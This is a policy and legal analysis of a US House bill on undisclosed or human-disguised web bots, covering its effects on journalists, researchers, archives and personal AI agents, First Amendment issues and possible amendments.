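For a first violation of the general ban on deception, the FTC can usually get an order to stop but no civil penalty. The bill would expand the FTC's powers mainly by letting it seek a penalty for a first violation. The FTC would also not have to show that the bot had misled a consumer.

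### What would become unlawful only under the bill?

The table compares existing law with the House bill for seven kinds of visit. It assumes the operator has no account with the site and has not agreed to its terms. "AI product" means a product that uses generative AI.

| Conduct | Existing law | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| A bot posing as a person collects prices from an open page for an AI product | Usually lawful | Unlawful |
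| A bot posing as a person copies articles from an open page for an AI product | Copying may infringe copyright; the disguise is usually lawful | Disguise unlawful |
| The same bot gets past a publisher's filter to copy the articles | Probably grounds for a DMCA claim | Disguise unlawful |
| An undisclosed bot noticeably slows a website | Probably trespass | Unlawful |
| An undisclosed bot burdens only a site's business, not its computers | Usually lawful | Depends on the meaning of "commercial operation" |
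| A fully disclosed bot knocks a website offline | Probably trespass; a crime if intended | Lawful |
| An undisclosed script reads 30 open pages a day without posing as a person | Usually lawful | Usually lawful |

The first row shows the clearest gap that the bill would fill. The bot takes facts, bypasses no barrier and puts no noticeable load on the server, so the site's owner has little to sue over. Under the bill, disguising the bot as a person would be enough for a violation because the facts go into an AI product.

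For copied articles, the bill would add a simpler case, brought by the FTC, to those publishers can already bring. The FTC would have to prove who ran the bot, that they intended it to look human, and that it was for use in connection with generative AI. It would not have to resolve whether training is fair use or whether a filter effectively controls access. The disguised requests SerpApi is accused of making for Perplexity would fit the second prohibition. Requests for a marketing firm that only tracks search rankings would not, even if SerpApi used the same method to get past SearchGuard, because they would not be for use in connection with generative AI.

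A company could do several things that publishers object to without violating the bill or, in most cases, existing law. It could send a fully disclosed crawler at a moderate pace to pages that robots.txt disallows, and collect the facts in them. It could use the articles themselves if a court accepted its fair-use defence. It could also get much of the same material from a search engine whose crawler the publisher allows.

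## Would the bill hurt journalists, researchers, archives and personal AI agents?

The House bill would leave most public-interest crawling lawful, because most of these bots can identify themselves or make too few requests to burden a site. The clearest exception is when a reporter or researcher disguises a bot as an ordinary visitor and uses generative AI in the work, which would be a violation even if the bot visited only one page. Personal AI agents are more likely than reporters to violate the bill, since they run on generative AI and often look like ordinary browsers.

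### Which bill are the critics attacking?

Much of the criticism concerns New York's bill. Noble (2026), in *“Stealth Crawlers” Are Not a Threat to the Open Web*, attacked it for the EFF three days before Laurel Lee introduced the House bill. In August, 18 civil-society organizations asked Governor Hochul to veto the New York bill. The Internet Archive (2026) joined them, although it says aggressive bots strain its servers too. Daly and Noble criticized the U.S. Senate bill for the EFF in November. Bailey and Vartanian oppose both the New York and House bills. Brown takes no side on the House bill, but asks whether every useful kind of bot could work under the same disclosure rule.

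The 18 groups' most specific objection, in a letter quoted by Alajaji and Noble, is that New York's bill would give news outlets "unchecked authority" to unmask crawlers by subpoena. That objection does not apply to the House bill, which gives website owners no subpoena power and requires disclosure of the bot's identity without mentioning its operator's. The groups also exaggerate when they write that New York's bill would require "all web crawlers" to disclose their identity and would effectively criminalize automated access. The New York bill covers only visits to news outlets, and its penalties are civil.

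The critics' broader arguments apply to both bills. These are that anonymity doesn't cause overload, and that some valuable work fails if the bot has to identify itself.

### Investigations that had to look like a shopper

Noble's main examples are two investigations of Amazon. In 2021 The Markup, a nonprofit news site, ran about 3,500 popular product searches and found that Amazon favoured its own brands and exclusive products over competitors with higher ratings. Its software identified itself as Firefox so the reporters would see what ordinary shoppers see. In 2016 ProPublica, another nonprofit, studied 250 products with a tool that simulated an ordinary customer, and found that Amazon steered shoppers to more expensive offers when cheaper ones were available.

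An accurate user-agent string could have ruined both investigations. Amazon could have blocked a bot named after The Markup, or shown it a fairer ranking than customers saw. In 2017 The New York Times revealed that Uber had similarly identified officials who were trying to catch its drivers and shown them a fake version of its app.

Neither investigation would violate New York's bill, because Amazon's store is not a news outlet. Bailey and Vartanian are therefore wrong that a journalist using an anonymous crawler to investigate tech companies would break New York's rules. The examples are better arguments against the House bill, which protects every website.

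Under the House bill, The Markup's software would be a stealth bot because it identified itself as Firefox and did not state its purpose. The first prohibition probably would not apply, because 3,500 searches would not noticeably burden Amazon. The second would not apply if the reporters did not use generative AI. A newsroom could probably repeat either investigation lawfully.

A small crawler has less protection on a small site. Suppose a reporter copies 20,000 records from a county court's website. At one request every five seconds, the job takes about 28 hours, and the server should be able to handle it. At 50 requests a second, it takes less than seven minutes and might make the site unusable. The reporter could avoid a problem under the bill by slowing down or by giving the bot's name and purpose. Disclosure usually does little harm to this kind of work, because public records are the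 same no matter who requests them. Bailey and Vartanian's leading example of such work is a 2022 Wall Street Journal investigation of more than 31,000 financial disclosures by senior federal employees.

They also worry that researchers who can't tell what counts as a burden will give up collecting data. That seems more likely for a freelancer or a graduate student than for the Journal, which has lawyers. Having the bot identify itself is an easy way to be safe, but it isn't an option for someone testing how a site treats ordinary customers.

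### When would a reporter's use of AI matter?

The Markup would plausibly violate the second prohibition if it repeated its disguised study and had a language model sort the products by brand. The reporters could sort the products by hand or with conventional software, but that restriction would hinder newsrooms more as they use AI for more of their analysis.

Some uses of AI would be easier to defend. If a chatbot wrote the scraper's code but no AI model handled the pages, the reporter could argue that the disguise was for collecting data and had no connection with the chatbot. Using a chatbot to proofread the finished article would be even easier to defend. But "in connection with" is loose enough that a newspaper's lawyer might advise keeping generative AI out of the project.

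The second prohibition could also obstruct outside testing of AI products. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse financial advice to people with foreign-sounding names. She writes software that poses as 500 ordinary users, each with a different name, and asks the same questions on the chatbot's public web page. The software is a bot posing as human users in connection with a generative AI service, so she would violate the bill as worded, even though she copied no one's articles. Many AI companies offer a separate connection for software that she could use without a disguise, but its answers may differ from those the public gets. The sponsors probably didn't intend to prohibit such tests, and a court might read the clause more narrowly.

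### Could a damaging story count as a burden?

The Markup's findings might have reduced Amazon's sales. If a burden on a site's "commercial operation" included any business it lost because of what someone did with its pages, a damaging story could trigger the first prohibition. On the narrower reading it could not, because the loss would come from the publication, not from how the bot visited. The broad reading would give news publishers' articles more protection from AI companies, but it would also expose their reporters to complaints from companies they investigate.

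A court would have good reason to reject the broad reading in such a case. The social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for millions of dollars in lost advertising after the group scraped posts for its research on hate speech. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in 2024 and found that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. In *Food Lion v. ABC* (1999), reporters lied to get jobs at a supermarket chain and secretly filmed there. A federal appeals court held that the chain could not recover damages for reputational harm from the broadcast without meeting the strict standards of defamation law.

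Only the FTC or a state could bring such a case, which protects reporters from most companies they anger but makes their risk depend on who holds office. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Texas's attorney general from demanding records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group. The court thought the demand was probably retaliation for the group's report that advertisements on X appeared beside extremist posts. The bill would give an official with similar motives a new reason to ask how a newsroom collected its data.

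### Security, research and price comparison

Critics list many other useful bots, but only some of them need to be undisclosed to work. The table applies the House text to several of their examples, using the narrow reading of "commercial operation".

| Work | Does it depend on hiding? | Likely result under the House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a million sites for barriers to disabled users | No | Lawful; a few pages per site are no burden |
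| Tracking public discussion of opioids | Rarely | Lawful if slow or disclosed |
| Federal scans for security weaknesses | No; organizations ask for them | Lawful |
| A security firm's visit to a suspected scam site | Often; scammers may show a known scanner a harmless page | Lawful unless the disguise is for use with generative AI |
| Looking for counterfeit goods | Often | Lawful unless the disguise is for use with generative AI |
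| Testing whether a shop varies prices by customer | Yes | Lawful unless the disguise is for use with generative AI |
| Comparing shops' prices | Sometimes; shops may block the bot | Lawful unless it strains a site or the disguise is for use with generative AI |

The exception for generative AI leads to odd results in security work. A firm that uses a language model to recognize scam pages, and disguises its bot so that the scammers don't notice, would violate the second prohibition even though it is trying to protect their victims. The FTC is very unlikely to sue over that, but the firm would be relying on the agency's discretion.

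The EFF has its own interest in the bill. In a July post, it noted that Privacy Badger, its anti-tracking tool, crawls sites anonymously to identify trackers. The House bill would probably allow this if the crawler visited lightly and used no generative AI.

### Web archives

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has preserved more than a trillion web pages, which Bailey and Vartanian say have served as evidence in hundreds of court cases. The Archive's crawler already gives its name, so the House bill would probably only require it to add a link to a page about its purpose.

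The greater danger to the Archive is that publishers will block it. Techdirt, citing the journalism site Nieman Lab, reported in June 2026 that more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the Archive's access. Major publishers had started earlier because they feared that AI companies would take articles from the Archive's copies. Owners of the local sites include USA Today Co., McClatchy and Advance Local, all of which support the House bill. These blocks, which the bill didn't cause, show that sites may still block a useful bot that identifies itself honestly.

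The bill could also make it harder for volunteers to save websites that are about to close. Suppose a discussion forum announces that it will close in 48 hours. Saving its 500,000 pages would take about three requests a second without a break, which could burden an old server. A volunteer could comply with the bill by disclosing the bot's name and purpose, but the forum's owner could then block it. Crawling slowly without a name would also be lawful, but most of the pages would disappear before the bot reached them.

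### Could a site block its critics?

Noble argues that sites block crawlers run by researchers, journalists and activists who criticize them. In her example, Facebook closed the accounts of researchers who were using software to study misinformation on the site and told them to withdraw their published findings. Bailey and Vartanian add that environmental researchers who collect corporate disclosures may fear retaliation from the companies.

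The House bill would make this kind of blocking easier, mainly by requiring bots to state their purpose. If a bot gave its purpose as "study of whether this store favours its own brands", the store would know to block it. "Research" would reveal less, but the bill requires a "specific" purpose. The requirement to give a name matters less, because a researcher could probably choose one that doesn't reveal her university.

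Noble's claim that such laws would let publishers "veto lawful public access" overstates what the House bill would do. If a site blocked a reporter's bot, the reporter could send it back disguised as Firefox without violating the bill, as long as the bot didn't burden the site and had no connection to generative AI. Other laws might still apply, especially the ban on circumventing technical protection if the reporter copied protected work.

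### Personal AI agents

An AI agent is a bot under the House bill even when it works for one person, because the definition lists AI agents. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to find the cheapest flight to Chicago. It opens 40 pages across five sites and sends the user-agent string of an ordinary Chrome browser. The agent is a stealth bot, but eight pages per site are no burden, so the first prohibition would almost certainly not apply to the traveller.

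The agent's developer could be in a different position. If a million customers gave their agents the same task on one day, each site would receive eight million page requests. A company that ran all the agents on its own servers would have deployed them all, and a court could reasonably consider their total effect. If the agents ran in customers' browsers, the developer could argue that each customer had deployed only one, much as Perplexity persuaded the Ninth Circuit that its customers were the ones who accessed Amazon.

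The second prohibition is the greater risk for personal AI agents. An agent that runs on a language model is already connected to generative AI, so the main question would be whether someone meant the agent to appear human. A developer who added random pauses and wavering mouse movements to defeat bot detection would have a hard time denying that intent. A customer who only asked for a flight hasn't disguised anything, but one who told the agent to tick a box marked "I am not a robot" might have taken part in the deception.

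Disclosure could hurt the traveller, because an airline that recognized the agent could refuse it or show it a higher fare. A refusal would do more harm to someone who uses an agent because a disability makes websites hard to operate, and the bill has no exception for assistive software.

Sites also have legitimate reasons to want to know whether a visitor is a bot. A shop that knew software was placing an order could ask the customer to agree personally to a no-refund condition. Disclosure might also spare some people from being mistaken for bots. The EFF warned in *EFF Opposes Unless Amended California Bill to Require Bot Disclosures* that detection based on mouse movements or typing can misclassify people who use speech-to-text, and that sites often wrongly block people who use privacy tools. Sites would need such detection less if most agents identified themselves, but they would still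 want it for bots that posed as people.

### Would the bill violate the First Amendment?

The House bill pressures bot operators to state a name and purpose, penalizes some disguises, and makes some public information harder to collect. The First Amendment protects the people who use bots, but courts could disagree about how much it protects them here.

#### Anonymity

Bailey and Vartanian rely on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Congress had told the Post Office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the law down, partly because people might be afraid to ask. The Court also protected anonymous speakers in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), when it sided with a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax.

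The House bill differs from the law in *Lamont* because the bot identifies itself to a website instead of the government, and anyone can still read the site anonymously in a browser. The Court has also accepted some identification rules. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages, even though the law requires adults to prove their age to see material they may lawfully view. Texas had an unusually strong reason, protecting children. Reducing the load on servers is a weaker reason for requiring names, since a named bot can cause the same load.

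#### Compelled disclosure

Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require businesses to include plain facts about their services in advertisements, if the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome. The Supreme Court applied this principle narrowly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it ruled against notices that California required pregnancy centres to display. A data firm's statement that it collects articles for AI training is at least similar to the facts that *Zauderer* allows the government to require, but a reporter's statement that she is investigating the site is not commercial and would reveal her plans to the subject of the story.

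Free-speech concerns also came up in earlier debates over bots that talk to people. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) observes that making a bot disclose that it isn't human seems at first to raise few such concerns, but goes on to examine how these laws could violate the First Amendment. In 2018 the EFF accepted that some narrow labelling rules could be constitutional, and suggested asking why it matters that the speaker is a bot and not a human. When a bot visits a website, publishers have concrete reasons to care, because they want to limit its requests and leave it out of their audience figures. Those reasons justify asking for the bot's name more than its purpose.

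#### Gathering information and hiding to do it

In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), researchers wanted to use fake accounts and scraping to test job and housing websites for discrimination. A federal judge in Washington let part of their First Amendment challenge to the federal hacking law proceed, and compared scraping with using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. The bill's first prohibition looks like a law that applies to everyone, so the government could respond with *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), in which the Supreme Court held that the press must obey such laws even if they make reporting harder.

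The closest cases on disguise involve undercover investigators on farms. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018), the Ninth Circuit struck down Idaho's ban on lying to enter a farm but upheld its ban on lying to obtain a farm's records. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Reynolds* (2021), the Eighth Circuit upheld Iowa's ban on lying to enter a farm. Using a disguised bot is arguably lying to obtain records, but a free website shows its pages to anyone, unlike a farm with its records.

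The second prohibition is also vulnerable because it applies only to disguises connected with generative AI. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using prescription records for marketing while letting others use them for other purposes. A company could argue that Congress had likewise singled out a use it disliked. The government would reply that it was regulating deception where the problem was worst.

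A court would probably uphold the first prohibition if it were applied to a scraper that overloaded websites. A reporter would have a much stronger defence if she were accused over one disguised visit because a language model helped to analyse the page. A court could rule for her without striking down the rest of the law, but she might have to go through an investigation or a lawsuit first.

### What supporters reply

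Supporters say the bill requires very little. The publishers stress in their San Saba News opinion piece that it "doesn't ban bots outright". Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance told MediaPost that technical tools cannot stop operators who disguise themselves, and called for "the most basic transparency disclosure". This answers the EFF's preference for technical measures, at least for bots that spread their requests across many home internet connections, but it doesn't address the problem of a reporter whose investigation would fail if the bot disclosed anything.

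Supporters can answer critics better with the bill's text than with their slogans. The House bill would allow most of the critics' examples, which involve few requests and don't need generative AI. Website owners also can't tell a reporter's disguised bot from a scraping firm's, so a right for reporters to disguise their bots would help scraping firms hide theirs.

Some of the bill's supporters employ investigative reporters, including The New York Times and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal. They evidently don't expect the bill to seriously damage their reporting, or they think protection from AI scrapers is worth the damage. But large newspapers can afford legal advice and a long dispute with the FTC, so their support is weak evidence of how risky the bill is for a freelancer or a small nonprofit newsroom.

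### How could Congress amend the bill?

California offers a precedent for narrowing a bot law. In 2018 its legislature considered a bill requiring every bot that talks to people online to disclose that it wasn't human. In a letter to the sponsor, EFF (2018) urged him to withdraw the bill because of its effect on free speech. The legislature instead limited it to bots that deceive people to sell them something or influence their votes, and EFF welcomed the change.

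The simplest amendment would clarify the first prohibition by requiring a "substantial" burden and specifying that harm from publishing truthful information doesn't count. This would protect investigative reporters while still covering crawlers that strain servers. Publishers would resist a definition that also excluded the loss of readers to AI answers.

#### Exemptions

Congress could exempt journalism, academic research, archiving and security testing. Sites could still block an exempt bot that disguised itself, but the bot's operator would have a defence if the FTC or a state sued. Federal copyright law already has similar exemptions for security research.

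Deciding who qualifies for the exemption is difficult because AI companies do research too, and a scraping firm could call its collection an archive. The exemption could exclude anyone who supplies the pages they collect for training commercial AI models. That would work for a newspaper or a university, but the Internet Archive can't control what everyone does with its public copies. Congress could exclude only those who supply pages deliberately, so that an archive would not lose the exemption because a stranger copied from it.

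#### A volume threshold

A threshold would be easier to apply because it wouldn't depend on the operator's profession. If the bill exempted anyone who made fewer than 1,000 requests a day to a site, The Markup could have stayed under the limit by running its 3,500 searches over four days, and a student with a small script would know that it was lawful.

The same threshold would let an AI company copy every article from a newspaper that publishes 100 a day. It would also fail to protect a tiny server from 900 requests in one second. Congress could set daily and per-second limits, but an operator could avoid them by dividing its crawling among several companies. A threshold would therefore suit the first prohibition, which concerns burdens, better than the second, which concerns deception at any volume.

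#### Limits on crawl rate

Congress could also drop the disclosure requirement and instead prohibit crawling too fast. This would be closest to the EFF's view that policy should target overaggressive crawling. It would cover a bot that identifies itself but makes 10,000 requests a minute, which the House bill allows. It would also have let The Markup's software keep identifying itself as Firefox.

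No single speed limit would suit every site, since Amazon can handle far more requests than a village newspaper. Each site could post its own limit, as ticket sellers do, but a company that disliked scrutiny might allow only one request a day. Congress could prevent that by guaranteeing every visitor a minimum rate, such as one request every ten seconds. That would allow 8,640 pages a day, which is enough for most investigations but also enough to copy many newspapers in full. A speed limit would do nothing about false audience figures or unpaid copying, and the FTC would still have to find the operators who broke it.

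#### A narrower second prohibition

The second prohibition needs a different change, because its problems come from the phrase "in connection with". Congress could limit it to disguised bots that collect pages to train a generative AI model or to supply answers in a commercial AI product. A reporter could then use a language model to sort search results, and a researcher could test a chatbot while appearing to be an ordinary user.

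Personal AI agents would remain a difficult case because many of them fetch pages for commercial AI products. Congress could require an agent to give its name but let it state a general purpose, such as "acting for a user", which would keep the user's plans private. Publishers would find a complete exemption harder to accept, since an agent's summary of an article can replace a visit to their site.
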